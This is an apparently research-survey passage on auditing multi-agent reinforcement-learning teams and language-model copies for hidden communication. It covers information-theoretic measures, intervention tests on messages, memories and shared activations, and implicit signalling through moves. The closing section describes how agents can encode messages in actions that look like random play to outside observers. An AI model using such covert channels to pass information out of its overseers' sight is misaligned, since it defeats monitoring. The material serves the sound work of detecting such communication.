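| Agent 1 tosses K and sends it to agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Agent 1 always plays 0, agent 2 always plays 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The public coin and the private toss give the same numbers in every column. Adding K to the record doesn't help tell them apart, because K determines both actions in both cases.

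### Why complete records give zero

The zeros in the "given S and K" column arise because each agent samples its action separately. Let x₁ and x₂ be everything that enters each agent's network at one step, including its memory and any messages. Once these are fixed, the joint probability of the two actions is the product of their individual probabilities, so I(A₁; A₂ | X₁, X₂) = 0. *IMAS²* (2025), which studies teams that gather information, uses the same argument for the agents' first actions.

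If an auditor conditions on every recorded input and still finds dependence between the agents' actions, either the record is incomplete, the agents did not sample separately, or the estimate is wrong.

But finding no dependence doesn't rule out communication, because any message is already part of x₂. In OpenAI Five, for example, the five copies share values through the cross-hero pool, and their inputs and memories determine those values. Conditional on all five copies' inputs and memories, the mutual information is therefore zero even if they use the pool constantly.

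To detect a message, we have to leave it out of what we condition on. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, propose a measure called private information flow:

I(agent 1's history and observation; A₂ | agent 2's history and observation)

This measures how much agent 1's information helps to predict agent 2's action once agent 2's own information is known. The result is zero, by the same argument as before, if the auditor counts the message as part of agent 2's observation, but it can be positive if the auditor leaves the message out. A report should therefore state whether the message was included.

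### What changes over several steps

Memory makes a common cause harder to find. Suppose S is visible only at step 1, and the agents act on it at step 2. Their observations at step 2 are blank, so conditioning on those leaves the full 1 bit of dependence. To remove it, we would have to condition on their memories or on what they observed at step 1.

Tessera and colleagues measure same-step coupling by conditioning only on current observations. They examined trained policies in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks and concluded that coordination often relies on this coupling rather than on a lasting influence of one agent's past on another's actions. But if the agents sample their actions separately, any true coupling must come from their memories or from something outside the observations, so it doesn't show that either agent affected the other during that step.

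All the learned policies depended on past observations to some extent, although memory clearly improved returns in only 43% of the scenarios. Leaving memory out because a task seems not to need it would therefore be risky.

Tessera and colleagues also measure directed information, which is how much agent 1's past helps predict agent 2's next action once agent 2's own past is known. Among three tasks they examined closely, this measure was highest in the speaker-and-listener game, where the listener learns its goal only from messages. This is encouraging, but a common cause can also produce a high value. Suppose agent 1 sees S one step before agent 2 does, because the fog clears earlier on its side. Agent 2 then sees S for itself and plays 1 − S. Agent 1's past predicts this action perfectly and agent 2's past doesn't, so the measure is 1 bit for that step, even though nothing has passed between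 the agents.

Past actions are a further problem because they change what all the agents see later. *IMAS²* extends its independence argument over time only by assuming that each agent's local state develops independently of the others', given the shared environment. The ball game breaks this assumption whenever one copy kicks the ball into the other's view.

Conditioning on later events can even create dependence. Suppose each copy tosses a private coin to decide whether to push the ball, and the ball moves only if exactly one of them pushes. The tosses are independent. But if we know whether the ball moved, we can infer each copy's action from the other's. Conditioning on the ball's movement therefore raises the mutual information between their actions from 0 to 1 bit. An auditor should condition only on things that happened before the actions.

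All these quantities are also hard to estimate. Memories are long lists of numbers that rarely repeat exactly, so we can't count how often each action followed each memory. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) instead estimates the mutual information between memories and actions by comparing each data point with its nearest neighbours.

Small samples usually make the estimate too high. Suppose two agents toss independent fair coins, and each situation occurs only twice in the record. In a quarter of situations, both coins will change between the two occurrences, so they will look perfectly correlated and the estimate will be 1 bit. In the rest it will be 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0. Shuffling one agent's actions among comparable situations and recalculating the measure shows how large this error is.

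### Instantaneous coordination

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure called instantaneous coordination. It has one version for actions and one for messages:

I(agent 1's action at step t; agent 2's action at step t + 1)

I(agent 1's message at step t; agent 2's action at step t + 1)

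Despite its name, the measure compares consecutive steps. The delay gives agent 2 time to respond, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. If S keeps the same value for two steps and both agents follow it, the action version still equals 1 bit.

The measure can also miss real influence. Suppose agent 1 tosses a private coin and plays the result, which agent 2 sees. At the next step, agent 2 copies agent 1's action if S is 0 and does the opposite if S is 1. Agent 2 responds to agent 1 every time, but over many rounds all four combinations of actions are equally common, so instantaneous coordination is zero. Conditional on S, it is 1 bit.

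Lowe and colleagues give a similar example with messages. Two agents play a game whose rewards change at random every round, and agent 1 always announces its action truthfully. Agent 2 picks the best reply, which depends on that round's rewards. Averaged over rounds, agent 2 chooses each action equally often after each message, so the expected value is again zero.

Averaging can also hide rare influence. Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing each other through messages, and found that an agent's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Instantaneous coordination was high only when they restricted the analysis to steps with at least average influence. To find those steps, they had to calculate how the listener would have acted after a different message, which can't be done from a record of observations and actions alone.

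They also report the highest value for any pair of agents. This makes sense if only two members of a team coordinate, but it exaggerates chance results. A team of five has 20 ordered pairs, and the highest of 20 noisy estimates will usually be too high. The shuffled comparison should therefore also use the highest value across pairs.

### What to report

A useful report on a team of copies would give the return next to both baselines, and event counts next to the amount of work the team finished. It would also give the mutual information between actions, with and without conditioning on the shared observation. A large fall after conditioning suggests a common cause. A rise, as when agent 2 copies or reverses agent 1's toss, suggests a response that depends on the situation, if the auditor has not conditioned on a later event. The report should include the shuffled values and list everything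 the auditor conditioned on, especially memories, messages and random seeds.

Even together, these measures can't distinguish a public coin from a private toss that one agent sends to another. The two teams could produce identical records of observations and actions, so more games or a better estimator wouldn't help. Only evidence from outside those records can separate them, such as code that shows where K comes from, or an experiment that changes only agent 1's toss.

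## Testing by intervention whether one agent informs another

Suppose an auditor pauses a game just after the coin K has come up 0, changes agent 1's copy of the value to 1, leaves everything else alone, and resumes the game. In a team where agent 1 tossed the coin and is about to send the result, agent 2 now receives 1 and plays 0 instead of 1. In a team where both agents read a public coin, agent 1 acts on the false value, but agent 2 still reads 0 and plays 1. The two teams respond differently even though they had identical records.

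An intervention changes something about agent 1 while leaving any common cause as it was. If agent 2 then behaves differently, something must have reached it from agent 1. Correlation alone can't show this, because a common cause could also produce it.

### Messages that predicted actions but changed nothing

Experiments by Lowe and colleagues show that correlation can mislead badly even when agents have a message channel. Two agents play a matrix game, in which each agent has a table giving its reward for every pair of actions. Both agents see both tables. One agent, chosen at random, sends a symbol, the other replies with a symbol, and then both act at the same time. Messages have no effect on the rewards, so the agents are free to ignore them. Each agent has two, four or eight actions, depending on the game, with four, six or ten symbols respectively.

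Each policy was a small network whose two layers fed separate outputs for the action, the message and an estimate of the reward. Lowe and colleagues trained the agents with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely if it led to more reward than the network estimated, and less likely if it led to less. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. In games where their interests partly agreed, each agent settled on a single action. Lowe and colleagues therefore drew new random payoffs for every round, which made each agent's action harder for the other to predict and gave the agents a reason to announce what they would do.

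The agents seemed to signal their next actions in their messages. Speaker consistency (SC) is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. With natural logarithms, SC for two actions is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. In the 2×2 games, the agents reached about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random messages, so an observer who knew an agent's message could predict its action better than chance.

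Lowe and colleagues then trained agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before either agent saw it, so no message could affect play or learning. Speaker consistency stayed the same, and the average reward barely changed (1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 without, in the 2×2 games).

| How the agents were trained | SC in 2×2 games | SC in 4×4 games | SC in 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
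| Normally | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| With scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| With an untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| With separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows explain the false signal. Training makes the shared layers separate situations that call for different actions. The message output reads the same layers, so its symbols also tend to differ between those situations, even if its own parameters are random and untrained. When Lowe and colleagues gave actions and messages separate networks, most of the correlation disappeared. They found the same pattern in agents that remembered the previous five rounds. Many policies share layers, so an auditor should expect an agent's outputs to correlate with each other whether or not any teammate uses them.

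### The causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC) to measure listening directly. Jaques and colleagues developed a variant at the same time.

1. Generate a game and give both agents their observations.
2. For each possible message m, take the probability p(m) that the sender would send it.
3. Feed each message in turn to the listener, with the rest of its input fixed, and read off its action probabilities p(a | m).
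4. Compute p(a, m) = p(a | m) · p(m), and add these over all messages to get p(a).
5. Calculate the mutual information between message and action for this game, and average the results over many games.

The formula is the same as for speaker consistency, but it uses the listener's action and takes the probabilities from one game at a time. Suppose the sender is equally likely to send A or B. The result is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the listener goes left after A and right after B, and 0 if it goes left after both.

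Lowe and colleagues report minimum values of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for the three sizes of game, and describe these as the values when changing the message has no effect. The algorithm as printed would give 0 in that case. The reported minimums are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages, but Lowe and colleagues do not explain why. The most likely reason is that the program averaged p(a, m) over the M messages in step 4 instead of summing it. This would make p(a) too small by a factor of M. Mutual information divides by p(a) inside the logarithm, so the error would add exactly ln M to every result.

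The listeners almost always ignored what they received. The average influence above the floor was 0.022 in the 2×2 games, 0.005 in the 4×4 games, and zero to three decimals in the 8×8 games. Influence was within 2% of the floor, or below 0.028 out of a possible 0.69, in 89.3% of the 2×2 games. The share within 2% of the floor was 97.9% for the 4×4 games and 99.9% for the 8×8 games.

CIC as printed can fail to detect influence between copies with deterministic policies. Suppose the copy at 7 always sends 1 when it sees an opponent and 0 when it doesn't, and its teammate always acts on the message. In any single game, only one message has a probability above zero, so the mutual information is zero, and CIC is zero even though the teammate follows every message. An auditor can avoid this by giving all messages equal weight in step 2. The problem doesn't explain the low values that Lowe and colleagues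 found, because their senders varied their messages considerably.

Later papers refined these measures. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, grade listening by how many alternative messages would change the listener's action. They also define a message as signalling a particular thing if it still depends on that thing once everything else the sender has observed and done is known. This definition is useful for copies, because a message may correlate with a private input only because both depend on the shared observation. For longer games, Peters and colleagues describe a version of CIC that measures how much the messages reduce uncertainty about the listener's action once the rest of the listener's history is known.

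Influence can also change during training. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) applied CIC to a guide that sends messages to a learner in simulated navigation. In all but one task, the guide's influence started high and faded as the learner improved. An auditor should therefore test the version of the policy that will be used.

### What the messages could have added

The agents ignored messages that predicted each other's actions because the payoffs, which both agents could see, already made those actions about as predictable as the messages did. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks, called probes, to predict an agent's action from its opponent's input, with and without the message. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy.

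Partly conflicting interests may have given these agents a reason to distrust each other's messages, and copies on a team might listen more because they share a reward. But distrust can't explain why the messages also didn't help the probes, which had no interests.

A message about a shared observation is therefore likely to be redundant even if it is accurate. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence from teams of copies. Four predators hunted prey on a grid, and at least two had to be next to a prey to catch it. A team whose members could see each other but had no messages scored higher than every team whose members had messages but couldn't see each other. Teams with neither scored lowest.

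In another task, where three walking robots carried a package together, the result was reversed, and robots with messages did better than robots that could see their neighbours. Li and colleagues think this is because a robot sees only the robots next to it, while messages also bring information from further away.

### Removing a message and replacing it

To test whether a channel helps a team, Lowe and colleagues recommend training one team with the channel and another without it. They warn against switching the channel off in a team that has already been trained, because a network may fail on any unfamiliar input, even if the input it lost contained nothing useful. Lazaridou and Baroni add that lower success without the channel still proves little, since the channel gives the network extra capacity that may have helped it learn.

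Recent papers still have this problem. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), agents learned with messages but acted without them. Their reward fell from 2,527 to 982 on one simulated robot and did not fall on another. The paper concedes that finding out whether the task needs messages would require training a model without them. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures listening by the gain in reward when communication is on, but that gain doesn't show what the listener does with a message.

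The most important correction since 2019 is to replace a message with a real one from a different situation, which keeps the form of the input familiar and changes only its content. The best examples come from language models that exchange internal values instead of text. In the LatentMAS system, copies of one model work in sequence, and each passes on its key-value cache, the intermediate values it stored while processing its text. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tests several changes to this cache.

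On a set of medical questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, but replacing it with the cache from another question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache was about. On school mathematics, the model Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either the right cache or a mismatched one. It solved at most 2 problems in 500 when the cache contained random numbers with the same mean and variance as the real values. An auditor who had tested only with random numbers would have wrongly concluded that the receiver depended heavily on information from the sender.

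The result was very different when the receiver lacked the information. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender a short list of invented names and code words, and asked the receiver which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With the cache of a sender that had seen an irrelevant list, it answered about 24% correctly. With a cache from a different question, about 64% of its answers matched that question's list. A channel that carries nothing useful in one task can thus carry decisive information in another, so testing it when the receiver already has the information can't show what it can carry.

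Replacement can also separate effects that cancel out. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that the cache lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the same kind of mathematics problems by only 1.00 point. A cache from another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and restoring the right content recovered 5.17 of them. Cheng and colleagues tested this model on many more problems and found a content effect of only 1.52 points. The smaller figure is therefore probably closer to the truth, although the two studies ran the model with different settings.

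Zhang and Emu also let the receiver generate its own message, with the same amount of computation. On these problems, the receiver did at least as well with its own message as with the sender's, within the margin of error. This comparison suits copies well because a copy can often work out for itself what its teammate would have sent.

Mismatched messages have their own drawback, since they can mislead the receiver. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) split the two facts needed for a science question between two agents. The receiver scored 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the right one, and 46.8% with one from another question. The 34-point gap between the right and the wrong message proves that the receiver uses the content, but greatly exaggerates how much the content helps. In a lookup task, they changed the fact that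 the sender held, and the receiver's answer changed to match it every time. A predictable change like this is stronger evidence that the receiver uses the content than any drop in score.

### A procedure for teams without a channel

The same approach works for a team that has no channel, as long as the auditor can run the policy and the game.

1. Save a moment of a game completely, including every agent's memory and the state of the random-number generators.
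2. Run it twice without changes and check that the results are identical.
3. Change one thing about one agent and run it again with the same random numbers.
4. Compare the teammate's action probabilities at that step, and then its behaviour over the next few steps.
5. Repeat this for many moments, particularly ones where the teammate could use the information.

Each agent should have its own random-number generator. If the agents share one and the intervention makes one agent draw an extra number, all later draws shift and the teammate may act differently by chance. The test should measure the teammate's actions rather than the score, because an agent that loses useful information will play worse whether or not its teammate responds.

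The timing of a response shows how the information travelled. If the copies choose their actions at the same time, a change in one copy's behaviour can't affect its teammate until the next step, so a response within the same step means values passed between the networks. Later responses are harder to interpret because small differences spread through the game over time.

**Replacing an action.** In the hidden-opponent case, the copy at 7 stays where it is because it sees an opponent. If the auditor makes it run right and its teammate then kicks right instead of left, the teammate is responding to the move. Jaques and colleagues measure this influence by comparing the teammate's action probabilities after the actual action with the average of those probabilities over the alternative actions.

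This test doesn't show that the move conveyed anything private, since copies in the same-ball case may also react to an unexpected move. The teammate may also be reacting to the action's physical effect, such as by running after the ball if the replaced action kicks it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, showed how to isolate the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' choices. They extended the method in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), with an example in which a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient. A different treatment at one step would have raised the chance of success to 82%. Of this increase, 45.6% came from how the clinician and the AI would have responded afterwards, and 54.4% from the change in the patient's condition.

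Even the first figure doesn't measure communication, because the clinician and the AI may both have been responding to the patient rather than to each other. An auditor of the ball game could separate these two possibilities by putting the ball back where it would have been and changing only the position that the teammate sees.

Altering a private input is the most direct test of the definition adopted earlier. The auditor removes the opponent from the input of the copy at 7 but leaves the opponent in the game. If the teammate's kick changes, the copy at 7 was informing the teammate.

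The main danger is that the intervention creates an input unlike anything the policy saw in training. If the edited input puts an opponent at 9 but also shows no opponents nearby, the copy may act as it never would in a real game, and its teammate may respond to that. A safer method is to take the whole private part of the input from a real moment when the shared observation was nearly the same. If no such moment exists, the shared observation may determine the information, which would mean it isn't private.

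A copy may be acting on something it saw earlier, which changing its current input can't reveal. To test for this, the auditor can replace the copy's memory and watch whether its teammate acts differently. A blank memory is risky because the copy probably had one only at the start of games during training. A memory from a similar moment in another game is better.

Resetting a memory also erases what the copy remembers of shared observations. Suppose the agents in the earlier example, who both see S at step 1 and act on it at step 2, are copies. If the auditor resets one copy's memory between the two steps, the copies fail to coordinate, although neither has ever informed the other. The teammate's action at step 2 stays the same, however, so the auditor should watch the teammate. The auditor must also control for the teammate's own memory. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect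 Channels* (2023) measures listening by counting how often a message corrects an agent's wrong decision, but this measure is valid only for agents without an internal state. With agents that have one, both runs must start from the same saved memory.

**Cutting a shared activation.** If one network's internal values enter another's, the auditor can replace them in transit. Zeros and random numbers can cause the failures that Cheng and colleagues found, so values from a real situation are again preferable. In *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a system that finds paths for many agents at once, shuffling the messages among the agents lowered the success rate. Shuffling within one game is useful because it preserves any information common to all the agents.

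### What the results would mean for pooled activations

In OpenAI Five, shuffling the copies' contributions to the cross-hero pool would change nothing, because the pool takes their maximum, which doesn't depend on order. Suppose instead that the third copy's local map shows a dangerous spell, and the auditor replaces it with a safe map from a similar moment. If a teammate then becomes less likely to retreat, the third copy was informing it. Two further runs can show how the information reached the teammate.

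In one run, the pool receives the values the third copy would have computed without the change. In the other run, the third hero takes the action it would have taken without the change.

| Response when the pool's input is restored | Response when the third hero's action is restored | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Remains | Directly through the pool |
| Remains | Disappears | Through the hero's visible behaviour |
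| Disappears | Disappears | Through the pool one step later, as the third copy's previous action |
| Remains | Remains | Both routes, or one that the auditor has missed |

The auditor can decide between the possibilities in the last row by restoring both at once. If the teammate still responds, something else must connect the copies, such as the hand-written code that buys items.

If the teammate doesn't respond to the new map, the third copy didn't inform it about the spell in that situation. The teammate might still have learned of the spell from another copy. For example, if the second copy is also near a spell, the five values are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the maximum stays at 1 when the third value becomes 0. The auditor should therefore also change the maps of several copies together.

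Another possible result is that the team plays much worse when the auditor disrupts the pool, but changing a copy's private information never affects a teammate. The copies would then depend on the pool without using it to communicate. All five compute nearly the same values from nearly the same inputs, and the later layers may have learned to expect the maximum. The auditor could check this by giving each copy its own values in place of the maximum. These are usually slightly lower than the maximum, so a small loss of skill would not mean much. If the team played just as well, the copies would need little from each other through the pool.

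## Checking whether ordinary actions serve as signals

A team without a pool or any other channel can still pass information through ordinary moves, but only if those moves depend on something the observer doesn't already know. As in the same-ball case, an agent learns nothing from watching a teammate's move if the policy and the shared state already determine it.

A teammate's move can be informative if the teammate remembers something the copy never saw, such as an opponent that only the teammate could see a moment ago. The move can also reveal a random draw, or a plan that depends on such a memory or draw. Even an elaborate plan isn't private if it follows from the shared state alone.

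Private information matters to the team only if a teammate's best action depends on it. *GenCoord* (2026), which studies pairs of language-model agents, includes this condition in its definition of private information as information that a partner can't observe but whose consequences it needs to know to choose compatible work. In one of its tasks, the agents can make the same product in two ways, which differ in who does the crafting and which objects pass between them. An agent that knows only the product's name can't tell which part of the job is its own.

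An agent can respond to a teammate's position without learning anything else from it. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, describe a driver who approches some stopped cars, can't see why they have stopped, and infers that a pedestrian is crossing. This driver has learned something that the other drivers had seen, whereas a driver who only steers round the cars is reacting to where they are. If the pedestrian is in plain view, the stopped cars are still an obstacle, but they no longer reveal anything about the road.

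### The same move with and without a private bit

*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) quantifies this difference with a small game. Agent 1 sees a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then picks one of three moves, which earn the team 4, 3 and 0 points. Agent 2 sees the move and guesses the bit, and a correct guess earns the team another ζ points.

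If only agent 1 sees the bit, the team has two sensible options. Agent 1 can always make the 4-point move and leave agent 2 to guess blindly, which earns 4 + ζ/2 on average. Or it can make the 4-point move when the bit is 0 and the 3-point move when it is 1. Agent 2 then always guesses correctly, and the team averages (4 + 3)/2 + ζ = 3.5 + ζ. On average, signalling loses half a point on agent 1's move and gains ζ/2 on agent 2's guess, so it is worthwhile if ζ is greater than 1.

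Suppose agent 1 follows the signalling rule and makes the 3-point move. Agent 2 had given the bit a probability of ½ of being 1. After the move, that probability is

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

If both agents see the bit, agent 2's probability is already 1 before agent 1 acts, so the same 3-point move reveals nothing and wastes a point. The table shows both versions for ζ = 2.

| | Only agent 1 sees the bit | Both agents see the bit |
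|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's probability for the true value, before the move | ½ | 1 |
| The same probability after a signalling move | 1 | 1 |
| Average points if agent 1 signals | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Average points if agent 1 always makes the 4-point move | 5 | 6 |

An auditor could tell the versions apart by changing the bit in agent 1's input alone. If the bit is private, agent 2's guess changes with it. If both agents see the bit, agent 1's move changes but agent 2 can still guess from its own view. (Agent 2's network might have come to rely on the move anyway, so the auditor should first check the inputs to see whether the bit is really private.)

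Having useful private information doesn't guarantee that an agent's actions will signal it, either. If agent 1 first learns to always make the 4-point move, agent 2 has no reason to pay attention to the moves, and agent 1 then has no reason to vary them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. With ζ = 10, a team in this equilibrium would average 9 points instead of 13.5.

### Pursuers that see every position

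Grupen and colleagues studied a team that seems to communicate through position alone. Three pursuers chase an evader across a field whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on the right reappears on the left. Every pursuer sees every agent's position and heading. The pursuers have no communication channel, and each has its own separately trained network, so they aren't copies of one policy. The evader follows a fixed rule that steers it towards the widest gap between pursuers. A capture adds 50 points to the reward, and every other step subtracts 0.1.

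Slow pursuers that start from scratch almost never catch the evader, so they get almost no reward to learn from. Grupen and colleagues therefore began training with pursuers 1.2 times as fast as the evader and slowed them in stages to 0.4 times its speed. In the first stage, the pursuers also gathered experience by running straight at the evader.

The trained team could still catch the evader when moving at half the evader's speed. None of the three comparison teams succeeded at 0.8 times the evader's speed or less. One ran straight at the evader and ignored teammates, another followed a hand-written rule for encircling it, and the third had the same training but its members couldn't see each other.

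The most informative comparison is with the team whose members couldn't see each other. Each of its pursuers always approached from the same side, a division of roles fixed during training. This worked against an evader of equal speed but was too rigid against a faster one. Pursuers that could see each other also had preferred angles, but they departed from them during the chase, which is good evidence that they responded to each other's positions.

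Grupen and colleagues measured the influence using instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one agent's action and another's next action. The trained pursuers averaged 0.375 bits per step across all pairs, while the comparison teams reached at most 0.15. Since a pursuer's move determines its next position, which its teammates see, Grupen and colleagues interpret the difference as an exchange of implicit signals.

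But this measure doesn't rule out a common cause, and the evader is an obvious one here. If it runs north for ten steps, all three pursuers will tend to turn north, so one pursuer's heading will help predict another's next heading even if neither can see the other.

Grupen and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. The pursuers that ignored their teammates scored slightly higher as they became slower, although they should have scored no better than pursuers that moved at random. In one chase, with the pursuers moving at 0.4 times the evader's speed, their straight-line runs happened to form a triangle around the evader for 60 steps while it zigzagged inside. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination".

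The evader can also carry influence from one pursuer to another, as a kicked ball can. If one pursuer moves, the evader turns away, and a second pursuer watching only the evader turns to follow it. To rule this out, an auditor could leave the evader in place and change only where the second pursuer sees the first.

The trained team would very probably respond to that change, which would confirm that its members react to each other. It still wouldn't be communication under the definition based on private information. The policies are deterministic, and the networks that Grupen and colleagues describe have two hidden layers and no memory, so each move follows from positions and headings that every pursuer sees. Because the pursuers trained separately, each lacks its teammates' parameters, but those are fixed during play, and a network without memory can't gather evidence about them during a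 chase.

Conditioning on the whole state would reduce the 0.375 bits to zero, but a zero obtained by conditioning on a complete record wouldn't show that the pursuers ignore each other.

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, later used an intervention instead. Grupen's policies first estimate human-readable facts, such as which way a teammate is facing, and then act on the estimates. When Grupen replaced the estimates about teammates, coordinated agents performed worse, which distinguished them from agents that acted independently. This is better evidence that agents depended on their teammates than a correlation between moves, but it doesn't show that the facts were private.

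### A hint that means something else in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, moves carry private information because each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The team builds a pile for each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of the team's eight tokens on a hint. A hint points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank.

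Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can get enough tokens for at most 29 hints, too few to identify every card it needs to play. Good players therefore also get information from which action a teammate chooses. Even a hint isn't strictly a message channel, since it uses up a token the team may need later.

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two players that run the same policy. The players developed a convention in which a hint about red or yellow means "play your newest card". It could work like this:

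1. Player A sees that B's newest card is a green 1, which is playable because the green pile is empty. B can't see it.
2. B also holds a red card, so A is allowed to hint red.
3. The literal content of the hint is which of B's cards are red. This gives B no reason to play the green 1.
4. B considers what the newest card could be and rules out cards for which A would have acted differently. Mostly playable cards remain.
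5. B plays the newest card and the team scores a point.

If B's newest card had been unplayable, A would usually have done something else, and so would B. A's private view of the card therefore changes B's action, as the definition requires. After a red or yellow hint, the next action was to play the newest card in over 80% of cases. This figure alone doesn't prove that the hint caused the play, since the state of the piles is public and could have led to both. Swapping B's newest card for an unplayable one and rerunning the turn would show whether it did.

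The choice of two colours may be practical, since players can't hint a colour that their teammate doesn't hold. In a two-player game, an opening hand of five cards contains at least one red card about 69% of the time, and at least one red or yellow card about 93%. The meaning itself is arbitrary. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes agents for which red means "play the second card", and reports that such meanings vary between training runs.

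The players of Foerster and colleagues carry out step 4 explicitly. Both keep the same estimate of the hidden cards and update it after every action u:

P(hand | u) ∝ P(hand) if the current rule would choose u for that hand, and 0 otherwise

This works only if both players know which rule is in use. In training, the policy has to try out new rules at random, so the players use a shared random seed to pick the same one. The seed contains no information about the cards, but it lets a player work out what the other player's move reveals about them.

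Considering the reasons for actions reduced uncertainty about the hidden cards by about 40%, compared with using only literal hints and card counting. Over 100,000 games, the players averaged 24.17 points and got a perfect score in 58.6%. The best known average for players who cheat by looking at their own cards was 24.9. Players who can see every card don't need hints, so the 0.7-point difference is roughly what the team still loses because its cards are hidden.

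Explicit reasoning of this kind isn't essential. Two ordinary networks with memory averaged 23.6 and 23.9 points, and all the best agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used two colours to mean "play your newest card". An auditor therefore shouldn't expect to find a separate component that interprets teammates' actions.

Human players can convey even more with one hint, through a move called the finesse. Suppose the red pile is empty and the next white card needed is the 2. One player tells a teammate, who holds the red 2, "this is a 2". The teammate will probably take it for the white 2 and play it by mistake. A third player, whose turn comes first, sees the coming mistake and infers that their own hand probably contains the red 1, which would explain the hint. They play the red 1, which makes the red 2 playable, so the hint produces two points by informing a player it wasn't addressed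 to.

### Rewarding agents for influencing or informing others

Jaques and colleagues found that movement served as a signal among agents that see different parts of a map. Five agents, each with its own network, earn rewards by collecting apples. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river. In the game Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where the agents have picked too many.

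Some agents received an extra reward for their influence on a teammate's action probabilities. The influence calculation holds the teammate's view and memory fixed, so the result, unlike instantaneous coordination, can't be high merely because both agents see the same thing.

In Cleanup, one rewarded agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple and to stand still otherwise. When it set off towards an apple outside a teammate's view, the teammate's probabilities shifted. Its movement had become a one-bit code for whether there were apples nearby. When the agent did not head for the apple patch, a teammate at the river could infer that no apples had grown yet.

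The influence reward raised the group's total reward from 89 to 190 in Cleanup and from 485 to 1,073 in Harvest. These totals don't measure signalling, because the influence reward could have helped in other ways. The evidence for the code comes from individual games, where Jaques and colleagues could see that only one of the two agents had the apples in view.

The software also gave each influenced agent the influencer's action directly, within the same step, even when the influencer was out of view. This input isn't a message channel, since the action also moves the influencer, but an auditor who finds one like it should still treat it as a direct route between the agents.

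An action can also influence another agent without giving it much information. In a test game, one agent was trapped in a box that another could open. The free agent opened the box in 88% of games with the influence reward and never without it. Opening the box greatly changes what the trapped agent does, but mainly because that agent can now leave.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, argue that maximising the mutual information between actions isn't enough to make agents communicate, and they reward information directly. Their agents share a policy network and a second network that estimates a partner's hidden cards from the partner's actions. If b is the probability a partner gives to an agent's true cards, the agent's bonus for an action is

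ln(b after the action / highest b so far)

Raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a bonus of ln 1.8, or about 0.59. If the partner can already see the cards, b starts at 1 and no action can earn a bonus. The bonus therefore rewards only what a move reveals, so an auditor could use it to measure how informative a move was. The auditor would need a separate test to show that the partner acted on the information.

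Tian and colleagues applied the method to bidding in the card game bridge, in a version where the opposing pair always passes. Each partner sees only their own 13 cards. A bid both describes the hand and commits the pair to a target, so bids can be costly signals, like the 3-point move. The agents in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020) started from a human-like bidding system and learned to improve on it, and a pair of them beat the bridge program WBridge5.

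### Signals hidden in good play

An agent can signal through its moves without doing any worse at its task. Suppose left and right are equally good and the policy normally tosses a fair coin between them. An agent with a private bit can go left for 0 and right for 1. To anyone who doesn't have the bit, the move looks exactly like a coin toss, but a teammate that has the rule can recover the bit.

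Sokota and colleagues turned this into a general method. They first train a policy to earn a high reward while keeping its choices as random as possible. The sender then matches its possible messages to actions so that, averaged over messages, every action keeps the probability it had before. The receiver needs the same policy so that it can repeat the matching and work out which message best explains the sender's actions. Copies of one policy would meet this requirement automatically.

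In one test, the sender had to cross a 4×4 grid from corner to corner within eight steps. The 20 shortest routes take six steps each, so they alone could distinguish 20 messages. With the two spare steps, the method transmitted one of 128 messages with optimal or nearly optimal accuracy while still reaching the corner. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, paired with a perfect receiver, conveyed the right message only slightly more than half the time.

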